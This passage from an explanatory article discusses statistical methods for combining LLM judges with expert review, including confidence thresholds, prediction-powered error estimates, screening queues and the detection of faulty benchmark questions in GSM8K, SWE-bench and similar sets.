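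The guarantee assumes that the labelled cases are an independent random sample of the kind of cases the judge will evaluate later. The search for a threshold also assumes that disagreement generally rises as the threshold falls. A new law or a new group of users could break the sampling assumption without anyone noticing. Jung and colleagues tested one violation of that assumption by setting the thresholds on outputs from some models and applying them to outputs from others. The method still met its target in more than 90% of the runs, though this is weak evidence that it would do so after a change of subject.

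In the main test on chat answers, the target was 85% agreement with humans. The models decided 63.2% of the cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data, in line with the chosen δ of 0.1. Accepting every GPT-4 Turbo verdict with a confidence of at least 0.85 met the target in only 0.1% of the splits. The guarantee left more than a third of the cases undecided, which is a lot of work if each one needs a physician.

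The guarantee covers agreement with the people who labelled the cases, who were not domain experts in these tests. GPT-4 agreed with lay users about dietary advice more often than with dietitians, so with a threshold based on lay labels, a judge could meet the guarantee even if dietitians would reject it. A hospital therefore needs labels from clinicians. The guarantee is also an average over all accepted verdicts. At a 5% error rate, about 50 of 1,000 accepted verdicts would be wrong, and all 50 could be about drug doses.

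### Later methods

In SCOPE, Badshah and colleagues estimate confidence with only two calls to the judge, showing it the same two answers in both orders and averaging its preference probabilities. If the judge prefers answer A with a probability of 0.9 when A comes first but only 0.4 when it comes second, the average is 0.65, and the verdict counts as uncertain. With Qwen2.5 14B as the judge, this confidence score had an AUROC of 0.777 on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, compared with 0.600 for simulated annotators.

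SCOPE also sets the threshold differently. For an error limit of 10%, each correct verdict above the threshold in the labelled set counts −0.1, each wrong one counts +0.9, and the total must be −1 or lower. Ten correct verdicts and no errors are enough, and each error requires nine more correct verdicts to offset it. This takes fewer labels than the 29 in the example above because the guarantee is weaker. SCOPE limits the error rate on average over all the labelled sets a team might draw, while Jung and colleagues limit it for at least a share 1 − δ of those sets. A hospital has only one labelled set and can't tell whether the limit holds for that set, so it may prefer the stricter version.

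In tests with a 10% error limit, the average error rate under SCOPE was just below the limit. The share of cases the judge decided ranged from 25% for the weakest judge on MT-Bench to 98% for a stronger one on an easier benchmark. The method needs the probabilities behind the judge's answer, which developers can't always get from a commercial model.

Both methods choose between only two answers, though *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends such guarantees to more than two. But a team that reviews outputs one by one needs to know whether each answer is acceptable, not which is best. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies selective evaluation to single answers to factual questions, which the judge labels "true" or "false". If the judge's confidence is low, the software searches the web and runs the judge again with the results. If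 confidence is still low, the software leaves the case for a human, although the researchers did not carry out that last step.

With an error limit of 20%, Qwen3 8B could decide 7% of the cases in one dataset without web search and 82% with it. Searching first could save experts from looking up facts that any reader could find. But a 20% error rate would be far too high for most expert subjects. With a 5% limit, no judge decided more than 21% of the cases on TriviaQA, one of the easier datasets, or more than 2% on HotpotQA, a harder one. The judges were all small models, and larger ones would probably do better.

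The guarantee has two further weaknesses. First, the standard bound holds only for a pair of thresholds, one for each stage, that is fixed in advance, but the software tries many pairs. The researchers also report a stricter version that corrects for this. Second, in the main results, another LLM decided which answers were correct by comparing them with reference answers, so an outdated reference would distort the thresholds too.

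### Ignorance and real disagreement

Sending an LLM judge's most uncertain cases to experts may not be the best use of their time, because experts may disagree on those cases too. Jung and colleagues found signs of this in their chat data. On average, 90.2% of human annotators chose the majority answer in cases the models decided, but only 81.5% did so in cases the models left undecided.

Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, therefore separates two kinds of uncertainty. A judge may not know what experts think about an answer, in which case their labels are informative. Or the experts may really disagree, for instance about whether an answer should mention a rare side effect, and more labels will only confirm that. Statisticians call the judge's ignorance *epistemic* uncertainty and the experts' disagreement *aleatoric* uncertainty. Together they make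 up the total:

total uncertainty = expected disagreement among experts + ignorance about the experts' views

H(m) = E[H(p) | c] + I(y; p | c)

In this formula, p stands for the true shares of experts who would choose each label, c for the labels collected so far and m for the current estimate of p. H is entropy, which is zero if all the experts choose the same label and highest if they split evenly. The last term, I, is how much the next expert's label, y, should reveal about p.

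The estimate m starts with the judge's prediction of how the experts would split. A statistical model learns from existing labels how many expert labels this prediction is worth. The software counts the prediction as that many labels and adds the real ones.

Suppose the judge predicts an even split on whether an answer is acceptable, and that prediction counts as much as five expert labels. If no expert has seen the answer, total uncertainty is 1 bit, of which 0.13 bits is ignorance. If ten experts have seen it and split five to five, total uncertainty is still 1 bit, but ignorance falls to 0.05 bits, so an eleventh expert would add little. Ranking by total uncertainty would give both answers the same priority, whereas Lail's method would put the unseen answer first.

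### Dice and sentence pairs

Lail tested the method on 500 imaginary three-sided dice, because their true odds were known exactly. Lail gave the judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, descriptions of the dice that varied in how informative they were. For each die, the judge predicted the results of 100 rolls and gave a confidence score from 0 to 100. The error in the table below is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities, which ranges from 0 to 2. The last column shows how much the predicted probabilities varied when Lail reworded the prompt.

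| Information in the description | Stated confidence | Error | Variation between prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9 | 0.53 | 0.0002 |
| Weak | 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.0008 |
| Directional | 59.1 | 0.34 (0.41 in the appendix) | 0.0018 |
| Strong | 14.8 | 0.007 | 0.0006 |

With no information, the judge's average stated confidence was 90.9, even though its predictions were poor. It may have treated the dice as fair, since it tended to predict equal odds in these cases. When the description revealed the odds almost completely, its confidence was only 14.8. Repeating the question in different words wouldn't have exposed the problem either, because the predictions barely changed.

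Lail's estimate of ignorance correlated much more strongly with the judge's real errors (0.66) and was almost unrelated to the true randomness of the dice (0.08). But total uncertainty also correlated with the errors (0.57), so separating the two parts gained little here. Lail also specified how informative each description was, an advantage the method wouldn't have in practice.

A second test used ChaosNLI, a set of 3,113 sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people had decided whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Lail gave the method between zero and ten of these labels per pair and compared rules for choosing 10% of the pairs for further labelling. Choosing the pairs with the most estimated ignorance removed 15.0 units of error. Choosing those with the most total uncertainty removed 8.2, which was no better than the 8.3 removed by random selection.

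However, choosing the pairs with the fewest labels removed 14.3 units, and the difference from 15.0 is well within the margin of error. The judge was about equally familiar with all the pairs, so the number of labels was almost the only information Lail's method could use to choose between them. The method beat counting labels in simulations where the judge's predictions were much more reliable for some items than for others, but the simulated data followed the method's assumptions.

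The 15.0 figure also comes from an exploratory comparison of seven rules. The version Lail had planned to test removed 12.7 units, and its lead over total uncertainty could have been due to chance. Both experiments used a single judge model, and ChaosNLI covers everyday language, not medicine or law. For now, a team can usually prioritize labeling an answer no expert has seen over one that several experts have already discussed. If the experts remain divided, more votes won't help, and the team needs a clearer criterion or a way to settle the dispute.

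### Matching the case to the right expert

Why an LLM judge is unsure can help determine who should review the case. Bachar and colleagues let their LLM give two kinds of inconclusive answer, one for missing evidence and one for a rule that doesn't cover the case. They suggest sending the first kind to senior reviewers and the second to the people who write the rules. They didn't test whether senior reviewers made better decisions as a result. However, the inconclusive answers seem to carry useful information, because removing them from the combined method made it more expensive for some models.

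The evidence for matching cases to specialised automated judges is more direct. In *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) used a small labelled set to find out which judges help on which types of case. On LLMBar, a benchmark that asks which of two answers follows an instruction better, their routing rule was right 73.3% of the time with about 3.5 judge calls per case, compared with 66.9% for asking all seven judges about every case. On a collection of general user preferences, adding specialists brought no benefit, and the rule kept a single judge.

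This is only an analogy for choosing between a cardiologist and a pharmacist, but one of its conditions also applies to people. Zhu and colleagues point out that a routing rule can use only information available before the specialist gives a verdict. For a human reviewer, that could be the subject, the country and the date of the case. In the tenant's case, nobody can tell which housing lawyer should review the answer without knowing the country.

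## How much expert review is needed, and what does it show about the unreviewed outputs?

Even if the right expert reads every flagged output, the team learns nothing about the unflagged ones. In an invented example, an LLM judge scores 10,000 outputs and flags 600, and experts confirm that 360 of those are faulty. An overall error rate of 3.6% would be correct only if the other 9,400 outputs were all fine. The 60% error rate among the flagged outputs isn't a reliable estimate for the full set either, because the judge picked them for looking bad. Based on these reviews alone, the total number of faulty outputs could be anywhere from 360 to 9,760.

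### A random check of the unflagged outputs

To find out, the team has experts review 400 of the 9,400 unflagged outputs, chosen at random. They find 8 errors, or 2%. If that rate holds for all 9,400, the judge missed about 188 errors:

360 + 9,400 × (8 / 400) = 360 + 188 = 548

The estimated error rate is therefore about 5.5%, and flagging found 360 of 548 errors, or about 66%.

The 360 errors were counted, but the 188 is an estimate based on only eight errors in a random sample of 400, and another such sample could easily have contained five or twelve. A standard 95% range for 8 in 400, the Wilson interval, runs from 1.0% to 3.9%, or 96 to 366 missed errors, so flagging may have found between 50% and 79% of the total. The next table shows how the range changes with sample size if experts find errors in 2% of each sample.

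| Unflagged outputs checked | Errors found | Likely number of missed errors | Share of all errors that flagging found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 52 to 658 | 35% to 87% |
| 400 | 8 | 96 to 366 | 50% to 79% |
| 1,600 | 32 | 134 to 264 | 58% to 73% |

Halving the width of the range takes about four times as many reviews. Even if experts find no errors in a sample of 400 outputs, there could still be about 70 missed errors. Each error in the sample stands for 23.5 outputs, so if an expert wrongly fails one good answer, the estimated number of errors rises by about 24.

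If a team has 1,000 reviews available and wants to stop faulty outputs, it makes sense to review all 600 flagged ones. If it only wants to know the error rate, it should review about 180 flagged outputs and 820 unflagged ones, which would cut the margin of error by roughly a quarter. That would leave 420 flagged outputs unread, about 250 of them faulty.

### Correcting the judge's scores with expert labels

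The judge's verdicts on all 10,000 outputs can make each expert label more informative, but they can't reveal the judge's bias. For pairwise comparisons, *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that the verdicts alone cannot separate an answer's quality from the judge's preference for a certain presentation, such as a longer answer. A few trusted labels can test for such a preference. Among 15 LLM judges, the cheap ones strongly favoured longer answers and the most capable ones did not, so a team should repeat the test when it changes the judge.

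According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or apply rough corrections. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a more principled method, which combines many cheap predictions with a few reliable labels and makes no assumptions about the model behind the predictions. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, apply it to LLM judges. Rewritten to count errors instead of correct answers, their formula is

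θ̂ = (1/N) Σ fᵢ + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − fⱼ)

Here f is 1 if the judge fails an output, and y is 1 if an expert fails it. The first term is the judge's estimate of the error rate, from N outputs that only the judge has marked. The second term corrects that estimate by the average difference between expert and judge on n outputs that both have marked.

Suppose the judge fails 6.0% of 10,000 outputs, and experts review another 500 drawn at random from the same source. The judge fails 36 of the 500 (7.2%) and the experts fail 32 (6.4%). The judge's failure rate is 0.8 points too high in this sample, so the corrected estimate is 6.0% − 0.8% = 5.2%. This is lower than the 6.4% estimate from the experts' labels alone because the judge failed a larger share of the sample than of the 10,000 outputs, which suggests that bad outputs are overrepresented in the sample.

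The estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many random samples. The first term averages out to the judge's true failure rate, and the second to the true error rate minus that failure rate. These averages add up to the true error rate, however biased the judge is. This works only if the judge is, on average, as strict or lenient on the reviewed sample as on the rest. If experts review only flagged outputs, they find none of the errors the judge missed, so the correction can never raise the estimate. With 600 flagged outputs and 360 confirmed errors, the formula would give an error rate of minus 34%.

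A weak judge can make the estimate less precise than the expert labels alone. To prevent this, statisticians multiply the judge's scores by a number λ:

θ̂ = expert rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate elsewhere − judge's rate in the sample)

If λ is 0, the judge has no influence on the estimate, and if it is 1, the result matches the first formula's. The best value depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track the experts'. For a judge with the pattern of errors in the 10,000-output example, the best value is about 0.55, which changes the estimate from 5.2% to 5.7%.

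*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that the share of labels a team saves this way is roughly the squared correlation between the automated and human scores, provided unlabelled outputs far outnumber labelled ones. In the 10,000-output example, the correlation is 0.61 and its square is 0.37, so the team would need about 37% fewer random expert labels for the same precision. The judge in the first section's table of 100 outputs agreed with the expert 80% of the time but would save only about 14% of the labels.

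Gao and colleagues tested the method on six machine translation datasets. They repeatedly drew small samples of human scores and estimated how much better one translation system was than another. When they used only scores from GEMBA, an LLM-based metric, the ranges that should have contained the true difference 95% of the time were very narrow and contained it only about 30% of the time. When they combined GEMBA's scores with the human scores, the ranges contained the true difference close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human scores alone.

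Two of their results matter for teams with few experts. With very small labelled samples, the usual significance test can produce too many false positives when comparing two systems. A permutation test, which repeatedly flips the signs of the score differences at random, was more reliable. Having reviewers score both systems on the same inputs also helps, because using different inputs increased the variance of the combined estimate by 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset.

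The method of *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects the score with two error rates of the judge, which a team can measure on a separate labelled set:

error rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (share of errors caught − false-alarm rate)

The false-alarm rate here is the share of good outputs that the judge flags. In the 10,000-output example, it is 240 of 9,452, or 2.5%, and the formula gives (6.0 − 2.5) / (65.7 − 2.5), or about 5.5%, as before. The formula still works if the labelled set has a higher or lower share of faulty outputs than the new data, but the judge has to catch the same share of errors in both.

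### Weighting cases with different chances of review

Most teams don't review outputs at a uniform rate. They may read every flagged output, one in seven unflagged answers about drug doses and one in 40 of the rest. They can still get an unbiased estimate if they divide each correction by π, the probability that the output would go to an expert:

θ̂ = (1/M) [ Σ fᵢ + Σ (yⱼ − fⱼ) / πⱼ ]

The first sum covers all M outputs, and the second covers only the reviewed ones. An output with a one-in-40 chance of review counts 40 times if it is reviewed and not at all otherwise, so on average it counts once.

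In the 10,000-output example, π is 1 for flagged outputs and 400/9,400 for unflagged ones. The judge flagged 600 outputs. Each of the 240 false alarms counts as −1 and each of the 8 missed errors counts as 23.5, so the total is 600 − 240 + 188 = 548, the same as before. The formula also shows why reviewing only the flagged outputs can't work, since π is then 0 for all the others and no weight can make up for that.

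Leaving out the weights can badly distort the estimate. Suppose 1,400 of the 9,400 unflagged outputs are about drug doses, and the team checks 200 of these and 200 of the other 8,000. The experts find 6 errors in the dose outputs and 2 in the others. If the team treated the 400 outputs as a simple random sample, it would again estimate 188 missed errors. With weights of 7 and 40, the estimate is 6 × 7 + 2 × 40 = 122. The team has to record each output's chance of review when it draws the sample, because it may not be able to work out those chances later.

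Selective evaluation, which accepts only the judge's confident verdicts, can cause a similar distortion. Dorner and colleagues warn that if a judge abstains more often on some models' outputs than on others', comparisons using the remaining verdicts may be biased. Having experts label a random sample of the undecided cases would correct this.

### Why a judge rarely saves more than half the labels

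Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how many expert labels an automated judge can save. Suppose the judge agrees with the true verdicts at least half the time, but no more often than the model under test is right. Then no unbiased method can save more than half of the expert labels, no matter how many outputs the judge marks. The proof covers pass/fail verdicts and uniform random samples.

If a model is right 95% of the time, a judge that passes every output also reaches 95% agreement, so a judge can have high agreement and still be no more accurate than the model. Such a judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model. Its mistakes are its false alarms and the errors it misses, while the model's mistakes are the errors the judge catches and the errors it misses. The missed errors count in both totals, so there are at least as many false alarms as caught errors, and at least half of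 the judge's flags are wrong.

At best, such a judge catches every error and raises one false alarm for each. If 100 of 10,000 outputs are faulty, it flags 200, including all 100 errors. It then agrees with the experts 99% of the time, but the squared correlation between its verdicts and theirs is only 0.495. With its help, 500 expert labels would give an estimate about as precise as 990 expert labels alone.

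This matters most when developers test a new model that is as strong as the judge or stronger. An older judge may still be useful, but they should expect to need at least half as many expert labels as they would without it. In experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, Dorner and colleagues found that even judges stronger than the model under test usually fell short of doubling the value of the labels. The exception was a much weaker model, Llama 2 7B. On the chat benchmark MT-Bench, GPT-4 nearly doubled the labels' value for some models but never fully did. These judges are old, but the proof depends only on how the judge's agreement compares with the model's score.

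Uncorrected scores can rank models in the wrong order. At 95% agreement, a judge's average score can still be off by 5 points in either direction, so two models' scores must differ by more than 10 points before their order is certain. The order can even be reversed when a judge marks yes/no questions by its own answers. If a model gets every question right that the judge does, plus some more, the judge will mark each extra correct answer as wrong, so better models of this kind get lower scores.

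The maximum saving is larger when judging is easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, it rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. Detailed criteria written by experts could make judging easier, but they take expert time to write, so they are worthwhile mainly when a team reuses them for many models. Dorner and colleagues also tried sampling separately from groups of similar outputs, but for frontier models this rarely raised the saving above a factor of two.

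### When experts have to approve every output

In some workplaces, an expert has to approve every output before release, so reviewing a sample isn't enough. A hospital, for example, may require a clinician to sign off each summary before it enters a patient's record. An LLM judge can screen the outputs first and send the ones it rejects back to the AI system for another attempt. *When to Screen, When to Bypass* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) models this as a system of queues in which AI workers write the outputs, LLM judges screen them, and human reviewers make the final decision. The model is used to find how much screening maximises the number of tasks that pass human review.

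In one of their examples, five AI workers each produce 20 outputs per period, three judges can each screen 30, and each reviewer can check 10. The workers get 30% of outputs wrong, and the judges reject 10% of the correct outputs and accept 20% of the wrong ones. There are always more tasks waiting than the workers can handle.

Five expert reviewers can check only 50 outputs, so they are the bottleneck. Without screening, 70% of those outputs are correct, so 35 tasks pass. With screening, about 91% of the outputs they check are correct, and nearly 46 tasks pass. The judges' false rejections do little harm here because the AI workers have time to redo the work.

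With ten reviewers, the experts can check all 100 outputs that the workers produce, and 70 tasks pass without screening. If the judges screened 90 of those outputs, they would wrongly reject about 6 of the 63 correct ones. The workers would have to redo these tasks instead of starting new ones, so only about 64 tasks would pass, and some reviewers would have nothing to do. Lin and Zhang's equations give the following results:

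| Reviewers | Tasks passed without screening | With as much screening as possible | With the best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.0 | 45.7 | 45.7 (screen everything) |
| 8 | 56.0 | 63.7 | 65.5 (screen about 65%) |
| 10 | 70.0 | 63.7 | 70.0 (screen nothing) |

The best policy depends on the number of expert reviewers and changes at three points. With up to about 6.2 reviewers, the judges should screen everything. Between 6.2 and 7.2, the judges are at full capacity, and the outputs they can't screen should go straight to the experts. Between 7.2 and 10, the AI workers are the bottleneck, so the team should screen less, even if the judges are partly idle. From 10 reviewers on, screening only creates unnecessary rework.

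AI workers are often much easier to add than physicians or lawyers, and with enough of them the burden of rework largely disappears. Many teams will therefore be in the first situation, where screening helps. But accepted outputs must be correct more often than unscreened ones, so a judge that rejects good and bad outputs at the same rate only adds work.

If judges can't screen everything, which tasks to screen first also depends on the bottleneck. Lin and Zhang compare a strict judge, which rejects 15% of correct outputs and accepts 10% of wrong ones, with a lenient judge, which rejects 5% of correct outputs and accepts 40% of wrong ones. Tasks with the strict judge should come first when reviewers are scarce, because about 95% of the outputs it accepts are correct, compared with 85% for the lenient judge. If AI workers are scarce instead, tasks with the lenient judge should come first,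 because only 16% of its rejections are mistakes, compared with 28% for the strict judge.

Lin and Zhang got these results from mathematics and computer simulations and did not test them in a real workplace. In 20 randomly generated cases, a policy based on their equations came within 1% of the theoretical maximum on average, even for small teams. The policy also limited how many tasks the AI workers took on. Without that limit, the queues kept growing even when the share of outputs going to the judges was right.

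The model also assumes that reviewers never make mistakes and that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, although in an extension, reviewers' feedback improves the second attempt. In practice, an AI system may fail the same difficult task repeatedly, and the rework would then cost more than the model predicts.

To use the thresholds, a team needs to know how often its judge wrongly rejects and wrongly accepts outputs. Routine review shows only the wrong acceptances, because rejected outputs never reach an expert. So the random check in this workflow has to include rejected outputs.

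## How do experts tell a model's failure from a faulty benchmark question?

A faulty benchmark question affects every model that answers it. An expert who sees only one failed answer can easily blame the model, but results from many models may show that the question is faulty. For example, if strong models keep failing a question that weak models get right, the answer key may be wrong. Researchers use such patterns to choose which questions experts should check.

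A few bad questions can change a ranking when scores are close. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, give the example of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score before other researchers revised the questions and the second-highest afterwards.

### What a total score assumes

The method in *Fantastic Bugs* starts with a response matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per question. The entry xᵢⱼ is 1 if model i answered question j correctly and 0 if it didn't. The sum of row i is model i's total score, Sᵢ, which benchmarks usually report as a percentage.

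Reporting only the total makes sense if it captures everything the results reveal about a model's ability. Two models with 70 correct answers would then be equally able, whichever 70 questions they got right. Statisticians call such a total a *sufficient statistic*. If a model's ability is also the only thing that links its answers to different questions, the results must follow the Rasch model, which comes from educational testing:

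P(xᵢⱼ = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − zⱼ))

Here θᵢ is the model's ability and zⱼ is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and if its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%. Every model is less likely to answer a harder question correctly, but on any given question, a stronger model always has a better chance than a weaker one.

This means that the chances of answering any two questions correctly rise together as ability rises, so the covariance between two questions can't be negative. The covariance between a question and the total must then be positive:

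Cov(Xⱼ, S) = Var(Xⱼ) + Σₖ≠ⱼ Cov(Xⱼ, Xₖ) > 0

Xⱼ stands for the models' results on question j and S for their totals. The question's own variance is positive unless all models get the same result on it, and the other terms are zero or higher. A clearly negative correlation therefore suggests that the question is faulty or that the assumption about the total is wrong.

### An example with five models

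In an invented example, five models have total scores of 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50. The three strongest get one question wrong and the two weakest get it right.

| Model | Total | Difference from mean (70) | Result | Difference from mean (0.4) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | +20 | 0 | −0.4 | −8 |
| B | 80 | +10 | 0 | −0.4 | −4 |
| C | 70 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| D | 60 | −10 | 1 | +0.6 | −6 |
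| E | 50 | −20 | 1 | +0.6 | −12 |

The products add up to −30. The squared differences add up to 1,000 for the totals and 1.2 for the results, so the correlation is

r = −30 / √(1,000 × 1.2) ≈ −0.87

The obvious explanation is a wrong answer key. If models A, B and C all gave the same answer and an expert confirms it is correct, fixing the key raises the correlation to about +0.88. If they gave three different answers, the question may be ambiguous or very hard.

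Five models are far too few for this correlation to be reliable, though. If two of the five get a question right by luck, they will be the two weakest one time in ten. With 1,000 such questions, about 100 would have a correlation of −0.87 even if every key were correct. A single mistake can also make the correlation strongly negative. It is −0.71 if only model A gets a question wrong.

Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. In their tests on GSM8K, a larger share of the flagged questions turned out to be invalid as the number and variety of models increased. Variety matters because models with similar training data tend to make the same mistakes, as LLM judges do.

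### How well the statistics work

GSM8K was a useful test case because earlier researchers had found ambiguous wording or wrong answer keys in 88 of the 997 questions. Truong and colleagues ranked each question by how closely its results correlated with models' total scores, and by two measures of how well its results fit those of the other questions. All three statistics found the invalid questions faster than simpler methods, such as picking the questions on which models disagreed most. But each found many invalid questions early on and fewer later, and the three missed different ones.

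The researchers then flagged 50 questions in each of nine benchmarks for review, based on each question's average tetrachoric correlation with all the others. This correlation estimates how closely the abilities behind two right-or-wrong results are related. On the benchmark where the method worked best, reviewers confirmed faults in 42 of the 50 flagged questions (84%). On GSM8K, the reviewer found 16 invalid questions that were not among the 88 on the old list, so some flags that had looked like false alarms were correct.

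Precision of 84% would save experts a lot of time, but the reviewers checked only questions that the method had flagged, with no unflagged ones mixed in for comparison. Reviewers who expect every question to be faulty may be quicker to find fault, especially with wording. Their expertise also varied. Two licensed medical professionals checked the three medical benchmarks, but the researchers relied on public sources such as Wikipedia for general science and several academic subjects.

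Many faults are easy to confirm once someone with the right knowledge looks. One medical question was about where a thyroid tumour would probably spread first, and the answer key listed the inferior thyroid arteries. The medical reviewers pointed out that such tumours don't spread through arteries and that the lymph nodes in the neck were the best option. In a Thai exam, the software that read the scanned page misread a 7 as a 3 because the two Thai numerals look similar. A reader who relied on a translation would probably not have guessed the cause.

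Other faults are more debatable. One GSM8K problem concerns a $20,000 car that loses value "at a constant rate of 21% per year" for three years. The answer key subtracts $4,200 each year and gets $7,400. The reviewer called this wrong because a percentage rate normally applies to the remaining value, which would leave about $9,861. One could also call the question ambiguous, but either way, an answer of $9,861 isn't evidence that a model is bad at maths.

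### From a suspicious pattern to a cause

*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) proposes another statistic, which measures how well results on one question predict results on the others. It allows for curved relationships and accepts partial marks as well as right-or-wrong results. Like the statistics in *Fantastic Bugs*, it only ranks questions by how suspicious they look. Hardy and colleagues don't try to infer whether a question has a wrong answer key, faulty grading or bad wording, or tests the wrong skill.

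The expert has to work that out from the question and the models' answers. The answers can suggest where to start:

| What the models did | Possible fault | Innocent explanation | What the expert can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong models agree on an answer the key rejects | Wrong or outdated key | The models share a misconception | Solve the question and consult a primary source |
| Strong models give several different answers | Ambiguous wording or missing information | The question is hard | List the assumptions each answer requires |
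| Right answers in an unexpected format lose marks | The grader is too strict | The question required a particular format | Read the outputs and the instructions |
| No model gets it right | Any of the above | The question is beyond current models | Work through a full solution |

Grading faults take the most work to find because the question and key can both look correct. One GSM8K problem asked for the total price of some popsicles and ice cream bars. The grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", the format used in the question. A mathematician who read only the question and the key would have found nothing wrong.

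An LLM can do some of this reading first. Truong and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 the first 100 GSM8K questions with their keys and several graded answers. Its instructions were to solve each question, look for ambiguity and then look for grading errors. For each question it considered invalid, it had to name the type of fault and give a short reason for the expert to check. (Whether such reasons sway the expert is a separate problem.)

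People who inspected the same questions found about 30 invalid ones, and over 90% of those had grading faults. The reported precision of 98% is hard to reconcile with these numbers, since 29 correct flags out of 30 would be 97% and 30 would be 100%. The 98% may instead be the share of all 100 verdicts that were right. Either way, noticing that "$7.00" equals "$7" is much easier than noticing an error about the spread of thyroid cancer, so the result is weak evidence of how useful the first pass would be to a physician.

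### When a sound question looks faulty

A model's total score can only summarise its ability if the questions mostly test the same thing. Suppose models D and E in the example were small models trained mainly on Thai texts, and the question was about Thai law. The correlation would still be −0.87, but the question and its answer key could both be sound. The models with the highest totals would know less about Thai law than D and E.

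Truong and colleagues derive when this can happen. If a benchmark tests several skills, each question j has a list of weights λⱼ that show how much it depends on each skill. The covariance between two questions then has approximately the same sign as

λⱼᵀ Σ λₖ

where Σ describes how the skills vary together across the models. If one question depends only on maths and another only on Thai law, this expression is just the covariance between the two skills. If models that are good at maths tend to be worse at Thai law, it is negative. A law question in a benchmark made up mostly of maths would then look faulty. If the skills rise together and no question penalises a skill, the correlations stay positive.

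Arguably, this is less of a problem for LLMs than for people. Hardy and colleagues suggest that one general ability may explain most of the differences between LLMs, because they all learned by predicting internet text. But this is a hypothesis, and Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* that the choice of models can matter a great deal. They ordered six models from weakest to strongest on a benchmark and had each answer every question 20 times. They flagged a question if stronger models did worse on it than chance would explain. Then they repeated the test with other sets of models.

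| Questions flagged | Qwen3 models | Qwen2.5 models | Mix of Llama, GLM and DeepSeek models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 8.87% | 3.79% | 28.13% |
| MATH (harder maths) | 8.18% | 4.25% | 7.27% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 56.25% | 48.21% | 57.59% |

On the same GSM8K questions, the mixed set of models led to more than seven times as many flags as the Qwen2.5 set. Many of the mixed set's flags must therefore reflect differences between the models. The Qwen2.5 flag rate is low enough that all of its flags could be false alarms, because the test allows up to a 5% chance of flagging a question that stronger models really are more likely to answer correctly. Hu and colleagues found concrete faults among the questions they inspected, but they stress that a flag alone doesn't confirm a fault.

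The statistics can also miss faulty questions. If every model gets a question right, or all get it wrong, there is no correlation to calculate. An outdated answer key may look fine if the models learned the same outdated fact. If strong models saw a benchmark in training, they may have memorised its wrong answers and get credit for repeating them.

### What expert audits found

The bioengineering benchmark *BioEVAL* had a better-designed review than most. Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026) first tested 21 models on 380 multiple-choice questions written by research groups in the field. They then chose the 20 questions that the fewest models answered correctly (zero to three of the 21) and 20 that all the models answered correctly. Seventeen experts reviewed these questions in random order without knowing which set each came from.

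The experts recommended changes to 16 of the 20 hardest questions, including two removals, but to only 5 of the 20 easiest, which every model got right. A difference this large would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0012). The reviewers often blamed ambiguous wording, more than one defensible answer, or vague superlatives such as "least important". Most of the models' worst apparent failures were therefore on questions that needed repair, but a question can also need repair when every model's answer matches the key.

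Ye and colleagues excluded all 21 questions from the scores, 19 of them only until experts have revised them. This kind of correction tends to raise scores. A model that answered 323 of the 380 questions correctly (85.0%), but none of the 16 faulty hard ones, would now score 318 out of 359 (88.6%). Neither group of 20 was a random sample, so the error rate among the other 340 questions is unknown.

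Coding benchmarks have a similar problem with tests. In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives the code of a real software project and a description of a problem, and writes a fix. Software tests then check whether the fix works. In a hypothetical case, the description asks for an error message when a date is missing, but the test accepts only the exact sentence that the project's programmer wrote. A model that worded the message differently would fail even if its fix was good. To recognise this, an engineer has to read the description, the model's code and the failed test, and ask whether a competent programmer could have known what the test required.

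OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. According to the website Useful Machines, 82 of them (59.4%) had serious faults in the tests or the description. Those 82 are about 16% of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, and the true share is higher if any of the other 362 are faulty. Human reviewers had screened all 500 when OpenAI created the benchmark, so earlier human review does not guarantee that a question is sound.

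The replacement, SWE-bench Pro, had the same weakness. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. The news site NeuronFeed reports that this estimate covers the 731 public tasks, which would mean roughly 220 broken ones. Some of the tests accept only solutions written in a particular way. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* also mentions vague and misleading tasks, and attributes the problems to the tasks being drawn from real software projects.

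Even problems written by specialists can contain many errors. In June 2026, the research institute Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. An error in a problem doesn't always change its answer, so this figure alone doesn't show how inaccurate the models' scores were.

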